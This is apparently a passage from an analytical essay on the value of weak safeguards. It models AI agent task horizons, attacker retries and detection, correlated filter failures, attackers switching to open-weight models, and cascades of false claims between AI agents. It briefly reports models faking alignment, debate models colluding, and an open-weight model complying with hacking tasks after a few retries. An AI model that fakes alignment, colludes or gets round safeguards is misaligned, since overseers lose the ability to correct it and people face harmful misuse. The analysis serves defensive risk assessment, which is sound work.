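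Since the half-life is inversely proportional to the hazard, a 20% cut in hazard lengthens the 50% horizon by 25%. For a task four times as long as the original half-life, this raises the chance of success from 6% to 11%. The number of finished tasks nearly doubles, but the chance of failure falls only from 94% to 89%. A weak intervention can therefore appear powerful if one counts successes rather than failures.

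Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the longest task on which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. In Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that supplied Ord's data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For the best AI model in the paper, the ratio was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Newer estimates, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fit the prediction less well.

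| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, any agent | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| The same, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |

For Opus 4.6, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, more than three times METR's estimate. Some of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and these few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced all results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon is then more than 0.2 of the 50% horizon, still below the 0.32 that the constant-hazard model predicts. Later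 models don't provide a better test, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

The hazard may fall as a task goes on, making an agent less likely to fail once it has survived the early part. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k* to Ord's model. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls with time if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above. Hamilton found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Because of these results, Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A *k* of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 0.15 of the 50% horizon, a ratio between the two estimates for Opus 4.6.

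But a success curve can have this shape even if the hazard is constant within every task. If half the tasks in a set have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight, average success is 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. If all the tasks shared one constant hazard, success on the eight-hour tasks would be the square of the four-hour rate, or 15%. The hazard appears to decline only because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

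Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the two explanations cannot be told apart from METR's curves and tries to distinguish them using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, the double success should be less common than the two-hour success, and if it rises, more common.

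Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older data, the five strongest models succeeded on both of two attempts more often than a constant hazard allows. In the newer data, the same was true of nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but of none when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed completing. The calculation also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data, such as that tasks of different lengths vary equally in difficulty. Even if *k* is above 1, the reason could be that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, rather than that errors build up within a task.

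The disagreement over *k* affects how much a weak intervention helps. If the intervention cuts the hazard by 20% throughout every task, the 50% horizon is multiplied by 1.25^(1/*k*). That is an increase of 45% for Hamilton's lower value of 0.6, 25% for a constant hazard (*k* = 1) and about 12% for a *k* of 2, which is close to Zhao's median for the strongest models in the newer data. Ord's 25% is a reasonable middle figure, but METR's data do not rule out the other two.

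### When being caught ends the attempts

Retries weaken a barrier because the attacker loses little by failing. The AISI ranges are an extreme case, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Some real systems may not be much better defended. When AISI ran AI agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

Now give each try three possible results. It succeeds with probability *p*, it gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. If *P* is the chance of succeeding before being caught, then an unnoticed failure leaves the attacker with the same chance *P* as at the start:

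*P* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*P*, which gives *P* = *p*/(*p* + *d*).

With no detection, *d* is zero and *P* is 100% for any *p* above zero, so cutting *p* by 20% only makes the attacker wait 25% longer. With detection, cutting *p* also lowers *P*. The table shows this effect for a single step and for a chain of six such steps in which being caught at any step ends the attack.

| Chance of being caught per try | One step, before and after a 20% cut in *p* | Six steps, before and after |
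|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| One-tenth of the original *p* | 91% → 89% | 56% → 49% |
| Equal to the original *p* | 50% → 44% | 1.6% → 0.8% |
| Four times the original *p* | 20% → 17% | 0.006% → 0.002% |

The elasticity for one step is *d*/(*p* + *d*), which is also the chance that the attacker gets caught before succeeding. If the attacker would nearly always get caught, a barrier is therefore almost as effective as it would be against a single try. Over six steps the elasticities add up, by the product rule, and cutting *p* by 20% at each step roughly halves the attacker's chances when *d* equals the original *p*.

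In the formula, "being caught" covers anything that ends the attempts for good, such as an arrest, a software update that closes the flaw, or the attacker running out of money. Delaying an attacker can therefore prevent the attack. If the defender has a fixed chance of repairing the flaw each day, an attacker who needs more days is more likely to be too late.

Shutting an attacker out has to be permanent, though. If an AI company closes an account and the attacker opens another, each new account gives them another try. With 100 accounts and a 1.6% chance of completing the six steps on each, the attacker succeeds 79% of the time. Halving the chance per account lowers that to 54%. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed at either rate.

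A safeguard can also provide the detection. Suppose a filter blocks one in five of the requests that would have succeeded, in a system that otherwise catches nobody. If the filter only refuses those requests, the attacker keeps trying and eventually gets through. If each of those refusals also locks the attacker out permanently, *p* falls to 0.8 of its old value and *d* rises from zero to 0.2 of the old *p*, so the chance of getting past the step drops from 100% to 80%. With such a filter at each of six steps, the chance of getting past all six drops to 26% of what it was without the filters. The proportional reduction would be the same if the attacker had only one try at each step.

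## Safeguards that fail together and attackers who change route

AI companies often apply several safeguards to the same request. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen what the user sends with one filter, and screen the model's answer with another. A harmful answer reaches the user only if all three safeguards fail. If each one misses 10% of harmful requests, multiplying the three miss rates suggests that 0.1% get through.

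Under the product rule, the layers' miss rates can be multiplied only if each later rate is measured on requests that the earlier layers missed, but companies usually test each layer on its own. Someone who writes in a rare language may get past all three layers because none of them had much training data in that language. The true combined miss rate could then be far above 0.1%.

### Common-cause failure

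A spare pump doesn't help if the flood that stops the main pump also stops the spare. Similarly, a company that stores its backups alongside its data can lose both at once, as happened in one incident with an AI agent. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, write that the nuclear industry has been at the forefront of work on such common-cause failures, and date the first guideline on modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

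The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components that are likely to fail together, for example because they share a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. When one component turns out to be defective, the NRC raises its estimate of the chance that the redundant ones will fail with it. In its experience, this added chance often accounts for a substantial part of the defect's risk.

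The simplest way to put numbers on such failures is the beta-factor model. It assumes that whenever the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, explains. Let *q* be the miss rate of each layer and *β* the share of its misses that come from the common cause. The chance that all *n* layers miss is then approximately

*P*(all miss) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ.

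With three layers, a 10% miss rate and a *β* of 10%, the common cause lets through 1% of requests, and independent failures of all three layers let through another 0.09³, or 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% expected from multiplying the three miss rates. A request that gets past one layer has an 18% chance of getting past a second, and one that gets past two has a 59% chance of getting past the third.

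The next table shows the effect of cutting every layer's miss rate by 20% while *β* stays the same.

| Share of misses in common (*β*) | All three layers miss | After the 20% cut | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 34% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 0.84% | 22% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 8% | 20% |

Three independent layers have an elasticity of 3, as do three steps of a misuse chain. At a *β* of 10%, the elasticity is only about 1.1, because most of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, and improving all three layers reduces that part no more than improving one would.

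Adding layers has little effect for the same reason. A fourth layer with the same weakness lowers the chance that every layer misses from 1.07% to 1.01%. If the company instead finds and removes the common cause, each layer's miss rate falls only from 10% to 9%, half the reduction from the standard weak intervention, but the chance that all three miss falls by 93%. Lowering each layer's miss rate from 10% to 8% by removing only misses that the layers do not share reduces that chance by less than 4%.

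### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A company may try to avoid a common cause of failure by using one company's model to check another's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

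On Helm, the average pair of models gave the same answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

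Suppose a company has two models answer each question and sends it to a person only if the answers differ. At the average rate of agreement on Helm, the models would give the same wrong answer to 60 of every 100 questions they both get wrong, so the person would never see those 60. If the models picked their wrong answers at random, the person would miss 33.

The 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't estimate *β*. *β* depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. A filter that only allows or blocks has just one way to be wrong on a given input, so for filters only the frequency of shared errors matters.

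Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closer to it. They had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 jobs, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings for a quarter of the 1,800 combinations. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, so when one model overrated a candidate, the other usually did too. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by a person makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

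Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The researchers suggest that models are converging as they improve. They also note that better models may prefer wrong answers that are nearly right. In either case, if a company replaces its filters with better ones, the remaining misses could overlap more. If new models halve each layer's miss rate from 10% to 5% but leave the 1% from the common cause unchanged, *β* doubles to 20% and the chance that all three miss falls by only 6%.

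Using more models may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject, so the 20% overstates how often the models shared a mistake.

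Choosing models for their differences can also mean using less accurate ones. In another simulation, employers hired the best candidates when they used the latest models. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about the methods developers use to make an AI system behave as intended. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, the three have five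 failure modes in common:

- AI capabilities become very high or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

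Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is pretending. But the two could collude, or argue at a level the judge can't follow. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai think this method would avoid both problems but might fail if a model learned to pretend early on.

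They conclude that the two techniques together would cover almost every failure mode on their list. In their analysis, the one gap is that both are vulnerable to models that behave differently in new situations. Debate is also unproven in leading AI systems.

The comparison is based on argument rather than tests and gives no failure rates, so we can't use it to estimate how much protection the overlap removes. Two techniques can share a failure mode and still fail at different times, because each has only some chance of failing when the triggering condition arises. The overlap among the three standard techniques is still a good reason not to multiply their failure rates.

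### How much overlapping layers still help

Layers that share weaknesses are usually still worth having. A single layer lets through 10% of harmful requests, while three layers with a *β* of 10% let through 1.07%, so the two extra layers stop 89% of what the first one misses. Even at a *β* of 50%, they stop half.

The beta-factor model may also be too pessimistic in assuming that the common cause defeats every layer. Suppose one harmful request in ten has unusual wording, and each filter misses half of these and 5.6% of the ordinary ones, or 10% overall. If the filters fail independently within each kind of request, all three miss 1.27% of harmful requests, which is close to the earlier 1.07%.

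But this system can respond very differently to a weak intervention. In each of the last three rows of the table, every filter's overall miss rate falls from 10% to 8%.

| Where the filters improve | Each misses, unusual wording | Each misses, ordinary wording | All three miss | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 50% | 5.6% | 1.27% | – |
| Ordinary wording only | 50% | 3.3% | 1.25% | 1% |
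| Both, in proportion | 40% | 4.4% | 0.65% | 49% |
| Unusual wording only | 30% | 5.6% | 0.29% | 77% |

An evaluator who reported only each filter's overall miss rate would rate the three improvements as equal. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to run all the layers on the same requests and record which requests get past all of them.

These averages also assume that attackers do not know which wording works. If they learn to use unusual wording every time, 12.5% of their requests get past all three filters, ten times the average. Improving the filters on ordinary wording then does nothing to stop them.

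### When the attacker has another way in

Attackers can also avoid a safeguard altogether. Suppose a fraudster who wants a company to pay a false invoice succeeds 10% of the time by email and 9% of the time by phone. A new email filter cuts the email success rate by 20%, to 8%. A fraudster who knows both rates switches to the phone and succeeds 9% of the time. The fraudster's chance of success therefore falls by one percentage point, half the drop in the email success rate, and a stronger filter would not reduce it further.

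If some fraudsters keep using email because they can't imitate a supplier's voice, the filter achieves more. With a share *s* of them switching, the average chance of success becomes

(1 − *s*) × 8% + *s* × 9%.

The reduction is the full 20% when no attackers switch, 15% when half of them do, and 10% when they all do. Even complete switching leaves some benefit here because the phone was the worse option for attackers to begin with. If both routes had started with a 10% success rate, complete switching would have left no benefit.

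The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished systems whose reliability depends on the sum of several people's efforts (total effort), on the smallest effort (weakest link) or on the largest (best shot). The fraudster who picks the better route creates a weakest-link problem for the company.

If half the fraudsters always used email and half always used the phone, the average over both routes would determine the losses, making this a total-effort problem. It would be a best-shot problem if the company accepted an invoice only after it passed both an email check, which misses 10% of false invoices, and a phone check, which misses 9%, and if the email check also missed every false invoice that the phone check missed. The phone check alone would then determine how many false invoices get through, which is 9%.

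| 20% cuts to the email rate | Email and phone rates | Weakest link | Total effort | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 9% | 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| One | 8%, 9% | 9% | 8.5% | 8% |
| Two | 6.4%, 9% | 9% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Three | 5.1%, 9% | 9% | 7.1% | 5.1% |

In the weakest-link case, the company should apply its second cut to the phone. This lowers the phone rate to 7.2% and the fraudster's best chance to 8%. In the best-shot case, it should keep improving the email check, which is already the better of the two.

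Varian studied what happens when different people are responsible for different parts of a system, because each may leave the effort to the others. If one company ran the email service and another the phone network, the email company could not reduce the fraud any further after its first cut. Only the phone company could, and it might not bear the losses.

### Open-weight models as another route

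AI companies are in a similar position. A company can put safeguards on a model available only through its own service, but an attacker may be able to use an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that a developer cannot withdraw such a model or ban its users after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. One model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers usually needed only a few more attempts to get it to comply.

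This route's usefulness to attackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI matched each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

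Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has made similar comparisons using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it put the average lag in overall capability since January at four months. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. Barry later tested the newer GLM-5.3 and estimated the lag for hacking alone at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

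| Source and date | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. It is unclear whether the narrowing continued, because Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range and the two used different tests.

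A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly weaker than the best closed US models. The Decoder reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two closed models that, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

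In the malware example from Murray and colleagues, blocking access to a model reduces attackers' success less when they can switch to one that is nearly as useful. Keeping one criminal group in five off a model that gives them a 65% chance of success cuts the average chance by 12% if the blocked groups work without AI. The cut shrinks to 9% if they switch to an open-weight model that gives them a 35% chance, and to less than 2% if that model gives them a 60% chance.

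A safeguard on a closed model can lose its effect without changing, because attackers can switch to another model. Suppose it cuts successful attacks by 20% for six months, until an equally capable open-weight model appears and every attacker switches to it. If attackers make attempts at a steady rate, the reduction over the full two years averages 5%. Even a safeguard that stopped every attack in those six months would average only 25%.

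Both figures would be higher if some attackers did not switch. The lag estimates measure what the models can do, not how many criminals would use them. Price is unlikely to deter many of them. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Governments could try to guard both routes, but the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk cover certain closed models and, so far, no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

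The delay is worth more if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the new models can find, which is why AISI describes it as preparation time. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore also need to get a fix to users quickly once it is public.

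## The threshold above which failures spread from agent to agent

When agents read each other's output, one failure can cause another. Suppose each agent that accepts a false claim passes it to 19 others, and each recipient has a 5% chance of accepting it. The reproduction number R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is then 19 × 5%, or 0.95. A safeguard that makes every agent 20% less likely to accept the claim lowers R to 0.76.

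In a branching model of the cascade, each failure causes R others on average, each of those causes R more, and nothing else limits the spread.

### Cascades that die out

One seed causes R failures directly, R² at the next step and R³ at the step after that. If R is below 1, the average size of a cascade, including the seed, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Lowering R from 0.95 to 0.76 shrinks the average cascade from 20 failures to about 4. This 20% cut in spread at each contact removes 79% of the failures because it applies at every step of the cascade.

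The elasticity of the average size is R/(1 − R), which is also the average number of later failures that trace back to any one failure. It is 19 when R is 0.95, 1 when R is 0.5, and 0.25 when R is 0.2, so reducing R has little effect on the average size when failures already rarely spread.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. At an R of 0.95, 39% of seeds cause no further failures, while about 4% lead to more than 100. At an R of 0.76, only about one seed in 3,000 leads to more than 100. These figures assume that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is a good approximation when there are many contacts and each has a small chance of passing the failure on. The cut in R therefore reduces the risk of a large cascade proportionally more than it reduces the average size.

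### Cascades that reach much of the system

If R is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs short of unaffected agents. Let *z* be the share of agents that have failed by the end. In a system of *N* agents there are then *zN* failures, and between them they make R*zN* contacts that would be enough to make an unaffected agent fail. If these contacts land at random, each agent receives R*z* of them on average and escapes all of them with probability exp(−R*z*). The agents that escape are the remaining share, 1 − *z*, so

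*z* = 1 − exp(−R*z*).

The equation has to be solved numerically. For an R of 1.2, it gives a *z* of 31%. For an R of 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so no cascade reaches a substantial share of a very large system.

The formula assumes random mixing, a large and closed population, and agents that are all equally susceptible. It also assumes that failure has a lasting effect, so an agent fails at most once. The formula does not depend on how fast failures spread, because *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, a study of epidemics, derives it from each individual's total risk over the whole outbreak.

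The next table applies the standard weak intervention at four levels of R.

| R before and after | Outcome before | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.4 | 2 failures per seed on average | 1.7 failures per seed |
| 0.95 → 0.76 | 20 failures per seed on average | 4.2 failures per seed |
| 1.2 → 0.96 | Large cascades reach 31% of agents | No large cascades, 25 failures per seed |
| 3 → 2.4 | Large cascades reach 94% of agents | Large cascades reach 88% of agents |

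Cutting R by 20% takes a system below the threshold only if R starts between 1 and 1.25. In a system of 10,000 agents with an R of 1.2, the cut reduces cascades from about 3,100 failures to an average of 25 at most. With an R of 3, most agents that avoid catching the failure from one neighbour later catch it from another.

Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, call this overdetermination. They calculated the number of further infections prevented by completely isolating one newly infected person. Below the threshold, this number is R/(1 − R). Above it, R(1 − *z*) replaces R in the formula, because only a share 1 − *z* of the population is left to infect by the end of the epidemic. Isolating one person prevents about 100 further infections when R is 1.01, 4.7 when it is 1.2, and 0.2 when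 it is 3. They expect the formula to be a good approximation only while its result is below 1% of the population, so the first figure applies only to a large population.

### How many weak safeguards it takes

A defender facing an R of 3 can combine several weak interventions. If each one cuts R by 20% and their effects multiply, *n* of them lower R to 3 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of 20% cuts | R | Share of agents a large cascade reaches |
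|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.40 | 88% |
| 2 | 1.92 | 77% |
| 3 | 1.54 | 61% |
| 4 | 1.23 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.98 | No large cascades |

The number of cuts needed is ln R / ln 1.25, rounded up, which is four when R is 2, five when R is 3 and eleven when R is 10.

In the payment fraud example, each additional safeguard prevented fewer frauds than the one before, but here the first cut spares 6% of the agents and the fifth spares 35%. Roberts and colleagues found the same pattern for isolation during an epidemic: each person who isolates makes the isolation of others more effective, until R reaches 1. A defender who can afford only one or two safeguards against a fast-spreading failure may do better to spend the money elsewhere, but one who has already installed four has a strong reason to add the fifth.

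The five cuts have to be independent, however. If five filters all stop the same fifth of the messages, R stays at 2.4.

### Fewer seeds or less spread

A defender can also try to prevent seeds. Cutting their number by 20% makes cascades about 20% rarer but no smaller, so the expected total number of failures falls by 20% regardless of R. The effect of cutting spread by 20% depends heavily on R. The table shows this effect for a very large system that recovers fully between seeds.

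| R before the cut | Fall in expected failures, 20% fewer seeds | Fall in expected failures, 20% less spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 79% |
| 1.2 | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 3% |

A 20% cut in spread prevents more failures than a 20% cut in seeds if R is between about 0.56 and 2.5. Outside that range, cutting seeds prevents more. When R is low, most failures are seeds, and when R is high, nearly every seed leads to a cascade that a 20% cut in spread barely shrinks.

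Preventing seeds looks worse if the outcome is the chance of any large cascade. With Poisson spread, the chance that a single seed sets off a large cascade equals *z*, which is 31% at an R of 1.2. Ten seeds in a year then give a 98% chance of at least one large cascade, and preventing two of them lowers that only to 95%. Roberts and colleagues similarly conclude that border quarantine does little to prevent an epidemic unless nearly every infected arrival isolates.

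The chance that a seed takes off also depends on how evenly failures spread. Roberts and colleagues compare the Poisson pattern with a very uneven one, in which a few infected people cause most of the infections. At an R of 3, a seed takes off about 94% of the time under the Poisson pattern but only about 24% of the time under the uneven one. A run of harmless seeds is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. Cascades that do take off reach the same final size under both patterns.

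### What makes up R in a system of AI agents

R combines several quantities that a defender could change separately. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sets these out for AI agents. It models the spread of failures between sessions, where a session is one agent at work with its own accumulated text. A session starts susceptible. It becomes exposed when it receives an unsafe plan from another session, and infected once it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers if it corrects itself, or if an operator isolates or resets it. The underlying model stays the same, because the text carries the failure.

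Seeds come from sessions that go wrong without any such influence. If each decision counts as an attempt, the earlier formula for many attempts gives the chance of at least one seed, so even a very small chance per decision adds up across a large group of busy agents. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and model versions can make seeds cluster, which the formula leaves out.

What happens after a seed depends on three other quantities:

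R = *λq*/*γ*.

Here *λ* is the contact rate, the number of sessions per hour that take in text from one infected session. *q* is the chance that a session adopts the unsafe plan after receiving it. *γ* is the recovery rate, so 1/*γ* is the average time a session stays infected. If an infected session reaches three others an hour for two hours, and each has a 20% chance of adopting the plan, R is 3 × 2 × 0.2, or 1.2.

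Cutting any one of contacts, adoption or time spent infected by 20% lowers R from 1.2 to 0.96. Cutting all three by 20% each roughly halves R, which is enough to stop large cascades if R starts below 1.95. Wu and colleagues argue that training agents to go wrong less often on ordinary work does not change the threshold, because the seed probability is not in the formula.

If the system contains different types of agent, one set of values for *λ*, *q* and *γ* is not enough. Wu and colleagues then use a matrix in which each entry is the average number of sessions of one type that an infected session of another type causes to fail. Here is an invented example with two types.

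| | Caused by one failing A session | Caused by one failing B session |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among A sessions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Failures among B sessions | 0.9 | 0.6 |

R is now the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, the factor by which failures multiply at each step once the mix of types has settled. Two failing A sessions and three failing B sessions cause, on average, 2.4 further failures among A sessions and 3.6 among B sessions. Each count is 1.2 times the previous one, so R is 1.2. A company that tested each type only with copies of itself would find an R of 0.6 for each and might wrongly conclude that the mixed system was safe.

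A safeguard that cuts every entry by 20% lowers R to 0.96. The average cascade then has 31 failures if it starts in an A session and 21 if it starts in a B session. If only the B sessions become 20% less likely to adopt the plan, R falls to 1.08 and large cascades remain possible.

Wu and colleagues tested adoption at a single handover between agents, but they did not measure contact rates, recovery or R in a running system. They also had too little data to estimate how often seeds occur. As they point out, seeing no failures in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9% per task. Nobody could tell from such data whether a real system lies in the narrow band where a 20% cut crosses the threshold.

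In their model a session can also fail again after a reset, so the assumption of a lasting effect does not hold. The threshold stays at 1, but above it the failure can persist instead of dying out. If sessions become susceptible again as soon as they recover, the number of failing sessions levels off when each one causes exactly one new failure. At that point the share of sessions that are failing is 1 − 1/R. For an R of 3 that share is 67%, and cutting R by 20% lowers it to 58%. For an R of 1.2 it is 17%, and the same cut makes the failure die out.

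### When each agent reads only certain others

Agents in a workflow usually read the output of particular colleagues, which is far from random mixing. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, represent this with a contact matrix *A*, which has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. They track how a single false claim spreads over rounds of conversation. While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if

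*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

The transmission probability *β* is the chance that reading one agent's false claim makes another agent adopt it in a given round. The recovery rate *δ* is the chance that an agent drops an adopted claim in a given round. The largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix, *ρ*(*A*), works as an effective number of readers per agent. If five agents all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. If four agents exchange messages only with a central hub, it is 2.

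In each round, an adopter has a chance *δ* of dropping the claim and gains *βρ*(*A*) new adopters on average. For the five agents who all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. If *β* is 6% and *δ* is 20%, *βρ*(*A*) is 24%, which is above *δ*, so the claim spreads. Cutting *β* by a fifth lowers *βρ*(*A*) to 19.2%, just below *δ*, and the claim tends to die out.

Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. In one of their tests, they planted a codeword in a one-way chain of five agents and counted how many repeated it. The condition predicts no sustained growth in such a chain, because nothing returns to an agent that has already passed it on and the eigenvalue is therefore zero. Yet after five rounds the codeword had reached 92% of the agents on average. An error can ruin a pipeline without multiplying if it is passed along to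 the last agent, which produces the result.

For a pipeline, the product rule, which doesn't use R, is a better guide than the threshold. Xie and colleagues also fitted a 92% chance of transmission to the chain. If each agent has one chance to pass the error on, it gets through all four handovers 72% of the time. Cutting the chance at each handover by a fifth lowers this to 29%. The elasticity is 4, the number of handovers.

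### Small groups and short tasks

The threshold is sharp only in very large systems with unlimited time, and many groups of agents are small and short-lived. Suppose five agents work together, and each agent that fails has one chance to pass the failure to each of the other four. If that chance is 30%, R is 1.2, and cutting the chance by 20% lowers R to 0.96. In a very large system, this would end large cascades. Among five agents, the average number that fail, including the seed, drops only from 3.1 to 2.6. The chance that all five fail drops from 26% to 14%, which is a useful reduction but far from a sudden change.

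A time limit also blurs the threshold. If a task ends after three steps of spread, the average cascade in a large system contains 1 + R + R² + R³ failures, and this number rises smoothly as R passes 1.

| R before and after | Fall in expected failures, no time limit | Fall in expected failures, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.76 | 79% | 25% |
| 1.2 → 0.96 | Nearly 100% | 30% |
| 3 → 2.4 | 13% | 43% |

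When R is 3, the weak intervention prevents more failures with a time limit than without one, because it slows a cascade that still has agents left to reach at the limit. Near the threshold, the time limit reduces the number of failures it prevents, because most of them would have occurred after the limit.

The same effect appears in Xie and colleagues' fits to a group of agents arranged around a hub. With a light version of their defence switched on, the estimated *β* was 7% and the estimated recovery rate was zero, so the condition still predicted growth of about 12% a round. Yet only 18% of the agents held the false claim at the end, probably because the number affected takes six rounds to double at that rate. A weak safeguard that would fail in a system running for months can therefore be enough if tasks are kept short or shared memory is cleared between them.

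### Agents that see the same error more than once

The calculations so far treat each contact as a separate chance of passing on the failure. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls this simple contagion and contrasts it with complex contagion, in which someone adopts a behaviour only after a critical number of exposures. Repeated exposure has opposite effects on a weak intervention in the two cases.

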